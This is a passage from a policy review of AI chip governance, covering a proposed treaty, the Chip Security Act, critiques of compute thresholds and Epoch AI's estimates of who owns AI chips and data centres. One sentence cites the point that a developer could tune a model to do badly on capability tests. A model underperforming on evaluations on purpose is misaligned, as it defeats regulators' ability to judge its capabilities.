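The treaty would also give governments the power to know where the chips were, watch training runs and keep track of researchers. Scher and colleagues accept that a state could abuse this power, but they argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence it could control might leave perhaps one to ten people in charge of it. This argument will persuade only readers who already think superintelligence is a serious prospect. Some of those readers might find the treaty too lenient, since a country that withdrew would still have its chips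 and could start training quickly.

The largest obstacle is political. Scher and colleagues say that neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt. They warn that delay will let chips spread and become harder to track, and they suggest building up to the full treaty in stages. Governments could, for instance, declare sites with more than 100,000 H100e in the first ten days and sites with more than 10,000 in the next 30. The first stage would closely resemble targeted coverage, so the two camps could agree on it even if they never agreed on how far coverage should eventually extend.

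More secure chips would also make the plan less intrusive, because small owners could keep their servers on their own premises. Scher and colleagues want to gather chips into declared sites because today's chips are not secure enough to supervise remotely. They think secure mechanisms would take two to five years to develop, and that fitting them to existing chips could take another year or two if governments already knew where the chips were.

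### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, is broad in a different way. It is meant to catch smuggling, and it would apply to advanced chips exported from the United States, whether the buyer is a large cloud company or a start-up with one rack. It would not apply to chips that stay in the country, so it would miss Abilene, Colossus and Amazon's New Carlisle site, even though it could cover a small server room in Malaysia.

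*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) describes the version of the bill that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. The bill would require each exported chip to have a "chip security mechanism" that helps show whether someone has illegally diverted it. The mechanism could be software, firmware, hardware or something physical. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism, and its options include location checks by timed signals and periodic audits at the buyer's approved site. The requirement would also apply when someone re-exports a chip or transfers it within a foreign country.

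The bill's deadlines are longer than those in the version of May 2025:

| Step | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce requires a basic security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Commerce sets up reports of possible diversion or tampering | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Commerce assesses stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |

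Commerce would then have up to two more years to require the stronger mechanisms, though under the later version it "may" do so but does not have to. If the bill became law in December 2026 with these deadlines, the basic mechanisms might arrive in December 2027 and the stronger ones at the end of 2030.

Rehman, who has no legal background, complains that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, so a site's owner could move incriminating equipment before the auditors came. This seems a fair criticism, although Commerce could fix the problem when it writes the rules. Rehman also points out that the bill would allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of where every exported advanced chip is and who uses it. That record might be the most useful part of the bill for anyone who wants broad coverage, but it would not show what the chips were computing, and it would leave out all the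 chips in the United States.

The chip industry opposed the bill. Rehman assumes that industry pressure, mainly through the Semiconductor Industry Association, lengthened the deadlines, but gives no evidence. Sellers have a commercial reason to resist, since some foreign customers will not want chips that report their location to the US government. They would find it harder to argue that tracking is impossible. According to Newsroom America, *MIT Technology Review* reported in November 2026 that Nvidia had privately told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's backers in the House, that the required tracking was technically doable.

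Nvidia has since started to track some chips itself. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require specialist clouds outside the United States to use its free Fleet Intelligence software (Martin, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, 2026). The software uses server data and signal delays to check whether chips are where they should be, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), and it covers more than 100,000 GPUs. Those GPUs probably provide no more than 2 per cent of the computing power Nvidia had sold by the end of 2025.

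Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) adds that Nvidia gave no start date, and that the research group CSET puts the accuracy of such checks at about 20 miles at best. That is precise enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or Shanghai, but not whether 10,000 chips are in one building or spread across a city.

### The annual defence bill

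The Act is most likely to become law as part of the National Defense Authorization Act, the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move in July to include it with two other export-control measures. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Scott's agreement was the last one needed, and he gave it on 3 December, shortly before questioning Huang.

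The other two bills are mostly about what China can buy. The AI Overwatch Act would impose a ban of at least 18 months on selling China chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips, and it addresses Chinese firms' remote use of chips abroad. The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of the machines that make advanced chips. Nvidia helped get a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, removed from the previous year's defence bill.

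This time the leaders of both chambers had agreed to include all three bills. The final text was not yet public on 4 December 2026, though Faisal cited a Bloomberg report that it could appear within days. Until then, the deadlines in the March version are only a guide to what Congress will pass.

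## The case against building AI governance on large chip owners

Supporters of targeted and broad coverage disagree about how many chips to govern, but both think governing chips is a good way to govern AI. Other writers doubt this, although few would leave chips entirely ungoverned.

### Computing power as a measure of danger

The best-known objection is that the computing power used to train a model is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Hooker's *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) makes this case against the training thresholds in Executive Order 14110 and the EU's AI Act. She argues that neither justifies its threshold, and that no fixed threshold could work for long because developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with less training computation. They choose better training data, improve the model after the main training with techniques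 that need less computation, and let it do more computation when it answers a question, which a count of training operations leaves out.

Her evidence is that small models often beat much larger ones. Aya 23 8B easily outperformed BLOOM with only 4.5 per cent as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). But a model with few parameters can still take a lot of computation to train if it learns from a lot of data. BLOOM was also about two years older. The comparison is good evidence that methods improve, which defenders of compute rules accept, but weaker evidence that extra computation has stopped mattering among models of the same age.

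Stronger evidence came on 4 December 2026. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that day that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 operations each. Some of those models had advanced the frontier. Epoch AI estimates that training Grok 4 the year before took about 5 × 10^26 operations.

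Smaller runs need smaller clusters. The table assumes, as before, that chips achieve 34 per cent of their peak speed.

| Operations in the run | H100e needed to finish in 90 days | H100e needed to finish in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4) | 96,000 | 24,000 |
| 10^26 | 19,000 | 4,700 |
| 10^25 | 1,900 | 470 |

A cluster of 19,000 H100e has less than 2 per cent of Abilene's capacity and falls well below the 2023 order's reporting threshold. In the LessWrong thread *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for international agreements that depend on monitoring computing power. Another user replied that McCandlish had said "most" models, so Anthropic's most capable ones may have used more.

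The disclosure weakens the case for targeted coverage more than the case for broad coverage, whose supporters can cite it as a reason to track smaller clusters. But it does not show that anyone with 19,000 H100e could build a frontier model. McCandlish credits better algorithms for much of the recent progress, believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, and still calls computing power an important basis for AI research. Finding those algorithms takes a great many experiments, which also require chips. Few companies may therefore be able to work at the frontier for as long as the methods stay secret, which may not be very long.

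### Harm from small models

Some harmful uses of AI need so little computing power that no realistic chip rule would reach them. In *Small models, big threats*, Puri (2026), a researcher at RAND, estimated the computing power needed to repeat real disinformation, fraud and deepfake campaigns with AI. Puri broke each campaign into pieces of text, images and audio, measured the computation for each piece on an Nvidia V100 (an older data-centre chip), and varied the assumptions in repeated simulations. Ten V100s were enough for even the highest estimates, and a buyer could get them on eBay for a few thousand dollars.

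Ten V100s have roughly the computing power of one H100. Scher and colleagues' treaty would let anyone keep 16 H100s without declaring them, so even the strictest plan for broad coverage would not apply to these campaigns.

Lowering the limit would not help much. Puri also measured some ordinary uses of AI, including predicting protein structures and transcribing customers' phone calls, and every one took more computation than any of the harmful campaigns, so a limit low enough to catch the campaigns would also catch these uses. The objection therefore counts at least as much against broad coverage as against targeted coverage. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters, the kind he assumed, are good enough for all these campaigns. But he also found that the model size needed to reach one benchmark score had fallen about tenfold in a year,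 so any gap is unlikely to last.

*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) makes a similar argument about weapons. Gupta and Reddie report that Ukraine's military runs models with only millions of parameters on small Nvidia computers about one-fourteenth as powerful as an H200, a later version of the H100. They also describe a Chinese-origin dataset for training a model to identify radar and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. They argue that US policy never defined the harm it wanted to prevent, so limiting computing power became a goal in itself. They would define a dangerous system by what its users intend and what it can demonstrably do, and test for that with regularly updated benchmarks.

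### What defenders of compute rules answer

Defenders of compute thresholds mostly concede that computing power is an imperfect measure. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls thresholds "one tool among many" for regulators to use alongside tests of what models can do. Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril*, written in the GPT-4 era, argued that the leading language models had consistently been those trained with the most computation, so new dangers would probably appear in such models first. Anthropic's disclosure makes that assumption less certain.

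The better argument for compute thresholds is that a regulator can count chips before a model is trained, but can test the model only afterward. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) defends the thresholds partly because they allow intervention before dangerous abilities emerge. Puri points out that a dishonest developer could also tune a model to do badly on tests.

Other measures of training are also incomplete. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Replying for Anthropic in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) argues that this measure leaves out the second stage, reinforcement learning, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems.

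Regulators could update their thresholds instead. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* suggests a standing panel of experts, and Hooker proposes a threshold that moves automatically to cover a fixed percentage of each year's models, alongside an index of several risk measures. Without updates, the number of regulated models grows quickly. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 81 models will exceed 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, and 165 will exceed 10^25. But with a moving threshold, a model that was dangerous enough to regulate one year could escape regulation the next simply because other developers had trained bigger ones.

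Most of these arguments concern thresholds for models, which differ slightly from rules on chip owners. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a model below a training threshold could become as capable as one above it if its user spends far more computation on each answer. A law about training would miss this, but a rule on large clusters might catch it, because the extra computation also has to run on somebody's chips. However, the user could spread that computation over many sites.

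### Whether the rules would entrench the largest companies

David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, opposes a proposed federal threshold of 10^25 operations. He argues that compliance costs would burden smaller developers and give richer laboratories an edge, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2 December 2026). The threshold comes from a draft safety bill that he attributes to Anthropic. He estimates that the leading models use about 10^27 operations, a hundred times the threshold.

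*Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (24/7 Wall St., 2026) quotes an October post in which Sacks wrote that some of the bill's ideas "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", which is an argument for regulating a short list of companies. McCandlish replies that the lower threshold may affect Anthropic more than most developers, because its efficient training leaves more of its models between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP. That may be true, but Anthropic can afford the paperwork much more easily than a start-up can.

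Targeted coverage avoids most of this problem because start-ups and universities would have nothing to file. The problem is much greater under broad coverage, especially if small owners had to move their servers into a larger company's data centre, as they might under Scher and colleagues' treaty.

A short list of operators does less to answer Gupta and Reddie, who worry about influence as well as cost. They argue that when oversight depends on equipment a few companies control, those companies gain power over what evidence regulators see, which risks get attention and what oversight seems feasible. Covering only the largest operators would make a regulator depend on those companies. The proposal to use cloud companies as intermediaries could also create conflicts of interest. Anthropic rents Colossus 1 from SpaceXAI, so SpaceXAI would keep records of a direct competitor's computing use and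 might have to decide whether to cut it off. A regulator could, and probably should, make that decision itself.

Gupta and Reddie also see industry's influence in Commerce's decision to drop the AI Diffusion Rule within four months because of its burden on companies and its effect on diplomacy. That decision could equally be evidence against the idea that chip rules favour the largest firms, since firms do not usually lobby against their own advantages. But chip sellers and chip owners have different interests, so a rule that hurts Nvidia might still benefit Microsoft.

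### Who would control other countries' AI

Most countries have few AI chips of their own, so rules on the largest owners would in practice be American and Chinese rules. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a 2024 count of public cloud regions by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins. A region is a group of data centres from which a provider sells computing. Only 39 countries had one, and only 30 had one with GPUs. China and the United States together had 49 GPU regions, and the rest of the world had 52. The count is by location, and an American company can own a region in Europe or Africa, so countries probably depend more on foreign companies than these numbers suggest.

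Even rich allies of the United States have little AI computing power. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) reports that all of Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than Amazon's New Carlisle site. Australia, Italy and South Korea had no major known concentration of working AI chips. The paper proposes that democracies build more data centres, which would reduce dependence and lengthen the list of operators to govern.

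Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, is mainly concerned with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A country without large clusters can adapt a small open-weight model on ordinary servers. He argues that if governments restrict these models, such a country must rely on foreign clouds or turn to unsupervised suppliers. His evidence that countries would turn to unsupervised suppliers is mixed. He cites a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips before US prosecutors broke it up. But he also cites a survey in which 69 per cent of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using banned AI tools, and how staff respond to an employer's ban is weak evidence of how countries respond to export rules.

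Despite these worries, Gomes wants to govern chips. He would put secure modules in new ones to log large training runs and check in periodically with an oversight body, and he accepts that older chips would stay outside the system for years. He opposes control by one country, so several parties would have to approve any order to slow or disable a chip. He takes this idea from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which compares it to nuclear weapon locks that need more than one person's consent. Independent auditors would see a log of every intervention, and the powers would expire unless governments renewed them.

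The strength of the sovereignty objection therefore depends on the measure. A hospital in Brazil that rents from Microsoft loses very little if Washington only requires Microsoft to report its clusters, but it depends on American foreign policy if Washington can switch the chips off. Gomes cites Heim's warning that a remote off-switch could deter even allied countries from buying the chips. The conditions on US chip sales to the Gulf states already give Washington some control over clusters abroad without an off-switch.

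A particular weakness of targeting a few American companies is that other governments would have no say, because the rule would not need their agreement. A treaty would at least give them a say, though the one Scher and colleagues propose would give the United States and China the leading roles.

### Preparing society instead

The broadest alternative is to spend less effort controlling who can build powerful AI and more on helping society withstand it. This approach grew out of the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. The essay compares AI to electricity and the internet, technologies that transform society, rather than treating it as a separate species with its own plans.

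Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, apply this view to policy. They expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will depend mostly on how fast people and organisations change. They also expect highly capable models to remain widely available. If they are right, keeping such models away from dangerous people can work only for a while, and governments need other defences. They call resilience the most neglected of these.

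To build resilience, Puri suggests, governments could teach people to recognise AI-generated fraud, set up quick ways to report incidents, and guard the laboratory materials needed to turn an AI-designed virus into a real one. Unlike any chip rule, these defences would work whether the attacker used a million chips or one laptop. But they cost money and take a lot of coordination, and for some threats the attacker has the advantage. Puri notes that designing and releasing a pathogen with AI may be much easier than getting a vaccine to a whole population.

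Resilience also needs much more work. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) warns that US critical infrastructure operators are adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks. More money is now available for resilience, at least. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI", according to *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?* (Woollaston, 2026).

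Critics and supporters of chip governance disagree mainly about how much time society has. Kapoor and colleagues doubt that AI is close to taking over AI research. In their first tests, leading AI agents did open-ended research on their own, and expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. McCandlish, by contrast, expects progress to speed up as AI does more of the work on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, want governments to slow frontier development because they think it could threaten human survival. Better fraud detection would do little against such a threat, and a government enforcing a slower pace would need some way to find out who was training what.

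Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing change "can buy valuable time", and they favour a mixture of defences. Their position is therefore more an argument against relying on chip governance, whether targeted or broad, than against having any. Targeted coverage is easier to reconcile with their position, because it would need relatively little money and few officials, leaving more for other defences. They would find Scher and colleagues' treaty much harder to justify, because its enormous burden makes sense only if superintelligence could arrive before society has time to adapt.

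## How concentrated the ownership of AI chips and sites is

A few companies own most of the world's AI computing power, and ownership is even more concentrated at large sites. Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers' share of the computing power sold rose from 63 per cent in early 2024 to 71 per cent at the end of 2025. A training run the size of Grok 4's needs about 100,000 H100e to finish in 90 days, and six companies owned roughly 92 per cent of the capacity that Epoch AI had found at sites above that size by June 2026.

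Governments and universities used to own a much larger share of AI computing power. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues estimated that companies' share of the computing power in their dataset rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025. The dataset is useful for this history but not for a current count, because it covers only a small part of the world's clusters and Epoch AI last updated it in March 2026.

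### Turning chip sales into owners

No government or company publishes a list of who owns the world's AI chips, so Epoch AI has to infer one. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip-owner data describes how researchers first estimate how many chips the makers sold, mainly by dividing revenue by average prices, and then assign those chips to buyers.

Chips that a cloud company designs for itself are the easiest to assign to an owner. Through the end of 2025, Epoch AI attributes all TPUs (tensor processing units) to Google and all Trainium chips to Amazon, because it knows of few or no deliveries to anyone else. Google owns the most AI computing power, mainly because of its TPUs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned about 5 million H100e at the end of 2025, a quarter of the world total, including almost 4 million from TPUs.

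Nvidia's chips are harder to trace to their owners, because Nvidia has many customers and often sells through firms that assemble servers. Nvidia has told investors that the largest cloud companies accounted for about half of its data-centre revenue for most of 2025. Analysts at Bloomberg and the research firm Omdia have estimated how much each company bought. Epoch AI reconciles their estimates with Nvidia's statements, then checks the result against the buyers' accounts.

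Epoch AI puts Microsoft's share of Nvidia's data-centre sales in 2024 at 21 per cent. Analysts attributed about 19 per cent of Nvidia's total revenue that year to Microsoft, and data-centre products brought in about 88 per cent of that total. Epoch AI assumes that Microsoft bought only data-centre products from Nvidia, so its share of those sales is 19 divided by 0.88, or between 21 and 22 per cent.

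Large buyers also pay less per chip, so their share of the chips is slightly higher than their share of the revenue. If hyperscalers make up a fraction h of the market and get a discount d, the correction is:

chips per dollar, relative to the average buyer = (1 − h × d) ÷ (1 − d)

If h is one half and the discount is 5 to 10 per cent, a hyperscaler gets 3 to 6 per cent more chips than one would estimate from its spending.

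The buyers' accounts mostly support the analysts' estimates, but Epoch AI changed some of them. The 2024 estimates put Meta at about 11 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Epoch AI raised this to about 13 per cent for 2025 because, at 11 per cent, Nvidia's products would have made up a shrinking share of Meta's capital spending, which is hard to believe during an AI building boom. Epoch AI had less evidence for Oracle and settled on 7 to 8 per cent for 2025. This implies that Oracle bought a little over 500,000 H100e in the first nine months of the year and sent about half of them to Abilene, which seems reasonable for a company whose largest cloud customer is OpenAI.

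Epoch AI can estimate CoreWeave's holdings more directly, because CoreWeave is a public company that does little except rent out AI chips. The company disclosed 250,000 GPUs and 360 MW of capacity at the end of 2024, and 850 MW a year later. Epoch AI infers from the power and the mix of chips on sale at the time that CoreWeave owned 852,000 H100e at the end of 2025, including some it had bought but not yet switched on. As a check, Epoch AI calculated that the running chips should have earned $4.9 billion that year at typical rental prices. CoreWeave's actual revenue was $5.1 billion.

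SpaceXAI's total of about 550,000 H100e comes from estimates of the chips running at its two Memphis sites, so it probably leaves out some that had arrived but were not yet working. Epoch AI assigns all of Colossus 2 to SpaceXAI, though outside investors own part of it.

### How large the errors might be

To get error ranges, Epoch AI runs its model thousands of times with different values for the uncertain inputs, then reports the middle result and the range that contains 90 per cent of the results. CoreWeave's range is narrow, at 811,000 to 866,000 H100e. The range for Google's TPUs is 3.1 million to 4.5 million H100e, a spread of 1.4 million, which is as much as CoreWeave and SpaceXAI owned between them.

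A range like this can still be too narrow if its assumptions are wrong. The most questionable assumption is probably that analysts' estimates from 2024 and January 2025 still roughly held for the rest of 2025. Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing power in 2025 as in 2024, so 2025 matters far more to the total. The estimates for AMD, a smaller rival of Nvidia, are weaker still, because Epoch AI extends one firm's figures for 2024 and assumes only that Meta's share of the main AMD chips is between 30 and 60 per cent.

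Epoch AI slightly undercounts the hyperscalers' chips in at least one way. It leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design themselves, because the two companies make far fewer of their own chips than Google and Amazon do.

### How many owners it takes to cover most of the chips

The table below shows the owners' cumulative share of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, starting with the largest owner. Meta's 2.3 million comes from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Oracle's figure of about 1 million is a rough calculation, based on 8 per cent of the 13 million H100e that Nvidia had sold. The figure for Microsoft and Amazon is the remainder of the hyperscalers' 71 per cent.

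| Owner | H100e sold to it by the end of 2025 | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 5.0 million | 25% | 25% |
| Microsoft and Amazon together | 5.9 million | 30% | 55% |
| Meta | 2.3 million | 12% | 66% |
| Oracle | 1.0 million | 5% | 71% |
| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | 4% | 75% |
| SpaceXAI | 0.55 million | 3% | 78% |
| Tesla (September 2025, training and research only) | 0.12 million | 1% | 79% |
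| All Chinese companies, without smuggled chips | about 1 million | 5% | 84% |
| Everyone else | 3.2 million | 16% | 100% |

Three companies together own more than half of the AI computing power. Google, the largest owner, has only a quarter, so no two companies own half. Amazon and Meta may be close enough in size to swap ranks, but Google and Microsoft pass 50 per cent with either one.

It takes five companies to reach 70 per cent, and they only just reach it. In another summary of the same data, Epoch AI describes the five hyperscalers' share as "about two-thirds", in which case reaching 70 per cent would require CoreWeave as well.

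The data do not allow a firm count of the owners that together hold 90 per cent of computing capacity. The eight named companies and all Chinese owners together hold 84 per cent, so a rule meant to cover 90 per cent would have to reach another 1.2 million H100e held by owners that Epoch AI cannot list. Many of these owners are specialist clouds, of which there are at least dozens. Some are companies building computing capacity for a particular country with its government's support. Sales to that market made up 15 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025.

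CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 specialist clouds in the United States and Europe combined. If this is also true of computing power, those 15 own at most 4 per cent of the total. Adding them brings the list to 23 companies plus all the Chinese owners, which together hold no more than 88 per cent. A rule meant to cover 90 per cent of the chips would then probably have to include at least 30 owners, though the number could be smaller if a few companies in Asia or the Gulf have very large holdings.

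Smuggling might prevent a regulator from covering 90 per cent of the world's stock. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100e of Nvidia chips into mainland China in 2024 and 2025, mostly through server assemblers and small Asian cloud companies. The upper figure is 8 per cent of the world's stock and half of the "everyone else" row. If that figure is right, a regulator would have to cover nearly every lawful owner to reach 90 per cent.

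A list of a few dozen companies could therefore cover roughly 85 to 90 per cent of the chips. This is well below the 99.9 per cent that a ban on training runs the size of Grok 4's would need under Scher and Thiergart's accounting test.

### What has changed in 2026

These ownership estimates are almost a year old. At the end of November 2026, Epoch AI's published figures still stopped at the end of 2025 because the numbers for early 2026 were not final when its researchers did the analysis. Using a newer dataset, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States. This does not update the ownership estimates, because it counts computing power by location and a company can own chips in many countries.

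The amount of AI computing power a company owns can change a lot within a year. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*. That is about half the computing power of all the TPUs Google owned at the end of 2025.

Google will not own all of the new TPUs. Anthropic, which used to rent nearly all its computing power, ordered $21 billion of them from Broadcom. Epoch AI expected about 600,000 chips to arrive during 2026 and counts each as roughly 2.3 H100 equivalents (H100e). If they all arrived, Anthropic would own about 1.4 million H100e, more than CoreWeave had at the end of 2025. Nvidia has also said that customers other than the hyperscalers led the growth in its data-centre sales in the quarter that ended in January 2026.

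The five hyperscalers' share may well therefore have stopped rising. But a regulator could easily add Anthropic to a list of operators. Growth spread over a hundred small clouds would be harder to cover with targeted rules, and the available figures cannot rule that out.

### The largest sites

Epoch AI also keeps a database of individual data centres, which is more recent than its ownership estimates. At the end of November 2026 Epoch AI listed these five as the largest in operation:

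| Site | Chip owner | H100e in operation | IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 MW |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle | 1,019,000 | 824 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon | 818,000 | 1,037 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio | Meta | 770,000 | 676 MW |
| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia | Microsoft | 769,000 | 636 MW |

The five sites had 28 per cent of the total IT power across the 99 sites in the database. New Carlisle uses more power than Abilene but has less computing capacity, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less 8-bit arithmetic per watt.

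Each of the five has a different owner. None belongs to Google, which owns more AI chips than anyone else but spreads them over more than a dozen campuses. Epoch AI estimates that the largest of these campuses, Pryor North in Oklahoma, had 637,000 H100e a few days earlier. SpaceXAI has the largest site, though it owned only about 3 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. A regulator that chose companies by their total number of chips might rank SpaceXAI seventh and give it little attention.

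Until the last days of November, Epoch AI ranked New Carlisle first by power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), dated 6 November, lists Colossus 2 at 946 MW. Epoch AI had already published that number in August, when its latest satellite image of the site was from June. The change to 1,246 MW may therefore include several months of construction. Estimates for a fast-growing site are often out of date and are more likely to be too low than too high.

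### Estimating a site from the outside

Epoch AI's *Methodology* for the site database gives the steps from cooling equipment to a count of chips. Almost all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, so researchers can estimate the power from the size of the cooling system. In satellite images they identify the type of cooling unit, count the units, measure their fans and compare them with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. They then calculate:

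IT power = cooling capacity of one unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead allows for heat from lights and power supplies. At one Google building in Omaha, the researchers saw seven cooling towers, each with two 5.5-metre fans, and estimated 210.5 MW of cooling. The towers' water flow, listed in a permit, converts to about 212 MW.

Air-quality permits can also provide a second estimate of a data centre's power. Data centres need these permits for their diesel generators, and the applications often list the number and size of the generators. Owners often buy enough generators to run the whole site, so their total capacity indicates how much power the site needs. At Abilene, Epoch AI had six estimates of each building's power including cooling, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and chose 147 MW.

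The researchers then divide the power by what one chip and its share of the surrounding equipment would use. For 100 MW of IT power and Nvidia B200s, the kind of GPU inside a GB200, the sum is:

100,000,000 W ÷ (1,200 W × 1.74) ≈ 48,000 chips, or about 121,000 H100e

How concentrated ownership is depends heavily on the type of chip. When an owner has not disclosed the type, Epoch AI assumes the owner installed whatever it was buying about three months before the building opened.

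Estimates of power are fairly accurate. Epoch AI expects them to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. Larger errors happen, as when the researchers wrongly estimated 1.5 GW for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin after mistaking one kind of cooling equipment for another.

Estimates of computing capacity can be much less accurate, especially in China. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* records that on 6 November 2026 researchers cut their estimate for Huawei's Wuhu site from 97,000 to 53,000 H100e. They hardly changed their estimate of the site's power, but they now believed it had a different mix of chips.

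Ownership is sometimes a guess as well. In June, Epoch AI listed no owner for six of its sites. One of them, QTS Cedar Rapids in Iowa, is named after its host, the data-centre developer QTS. At the end of October, Epoch AI attributed the site's chips to Meta but marked the entry "speculative".

### What the site database leaves out

The database covered an estimated 46 per cent of the world's working AI capacity on 3 December 2026, so it probably misses more than half. At the low end of Epoch AI's range for coverage, it misses 70 per cent.

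Researchers calculate coverage by dividing the computing capacity they have found by the capacity of all the chips sold up to about three months earlier. For 31 March 2026, *Largest AI Data Center* compares 5.2 million H100e in operation with 20.2 million sold, which gives 26 per cent coverage. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reports that the database had just over 60 sites and 27 per cent coverage in July. By mid-September the database had 86 sites and 44 per cent coverage. Coverage rose by 17 points in about two months while the world's stock of chips was also growing, so the sites missing in July must have held a lot of computing power in total.

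Many of the sites still missing from Epoch AI's data are small. Epoch AI generally adds a site only if it will have at least about 100 MW of IT power when finished, though the threshold is lower outside the United States. It also leaves out most data centres that opened before 2024. Some of Amazon's standard buildings have no visible fans and could hold tens of thousands of chips without looking unusual from above.

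These omissions probably make ownership look more concentrated than it is. Small companies tend to have small sites, so a count of owners from the database will be too low, and the largest owners' share of the tracked capacity will be too high. Globaia (2026), a website that republishes Epoch AI's data, gives some support for this. In its September copy, specialist clouds own four of the seven smallest sites: CoreWeave has two, Firmus has one in Australia and Nebius has one in New Jersey. Microsoft, SpaceXAI and Alibaba own one each.

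Some of the bias runs the other way. The older data centres and Amazon's windowless-looking sheds belong to hyperscalers, so including them would push the hyperscalers' share back up. The chip-sales data are a better guide to the total because they include chips in buildings that nobody has found.

### Who owns the sites above 100,000 H100e

The database is much more reliable for very large sites, because Epoch AI looks for those first and thinks it has missed few that are bigger than the ones it knows. The following count uses site-by-site figures Epoch AI published on 11 June 2026, including a few buildings it expected to open in the weeks just before that date. It covers 24 sites with more than 100,000 H100e each, which together hold 6.7 million H100e.

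| Chip owner | Sites | H100e in operation | Share | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 4 | 1,300,000 | 19% | 19% |
| Google | 7 | 1,280,000 | 19% | 39% |
| Microsoft | 4 | 1,180,000 | 18% | 56% |
| Amazon | 3 | 1,070,000 | 16% | 72% |
| SpaceXAI | 2 | 840,000 | 13% | 85% |
| Oracle | 1 | 510,000 | 8% | 92% |
| Unknown (DayOne Nusajaya, Malaysia) | 1 | 280,000 | 4% | 96% |
| CoreWeave | 1 | 130,000 | 2% | 98% |
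| Fluidstack | 1 | 110,000 | 2% | 100% |

Three companies own half of this capacity, four own 70 per cent and six own 90 per cent. It probably takes 30 or more companies to account for 90 per cent of chips of all kinds. The concentration of this capacity is the best evidence for the claim that a short list of operators would cover most of the places where someone could train a frontier model.

The order near the top means very little, because the differences between Meta, Google and Microsoft are smaller than the errors in the estimates, and capacity can change within months. By the end of November, Colossus 2 alone had more capacity than Meta's four sites had in June.

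The data are also uncertain for two entries near the bottom. The June figures included an Alibaba site with 130,000 H100e, but the table leaves it out because Globaia's later copy assumes weaker chips and gives it only 32,000. The cloud company Fluidstack's site, Lake Mariner in New York state, may not belong in the table either. Epoch AI's later records put it at 59,000 H100e until 31 October, when the figure rose to 293,000. Leaving out Lake Mariner would not change the number of companies needed to reach 50, 70 or 90 per cent.

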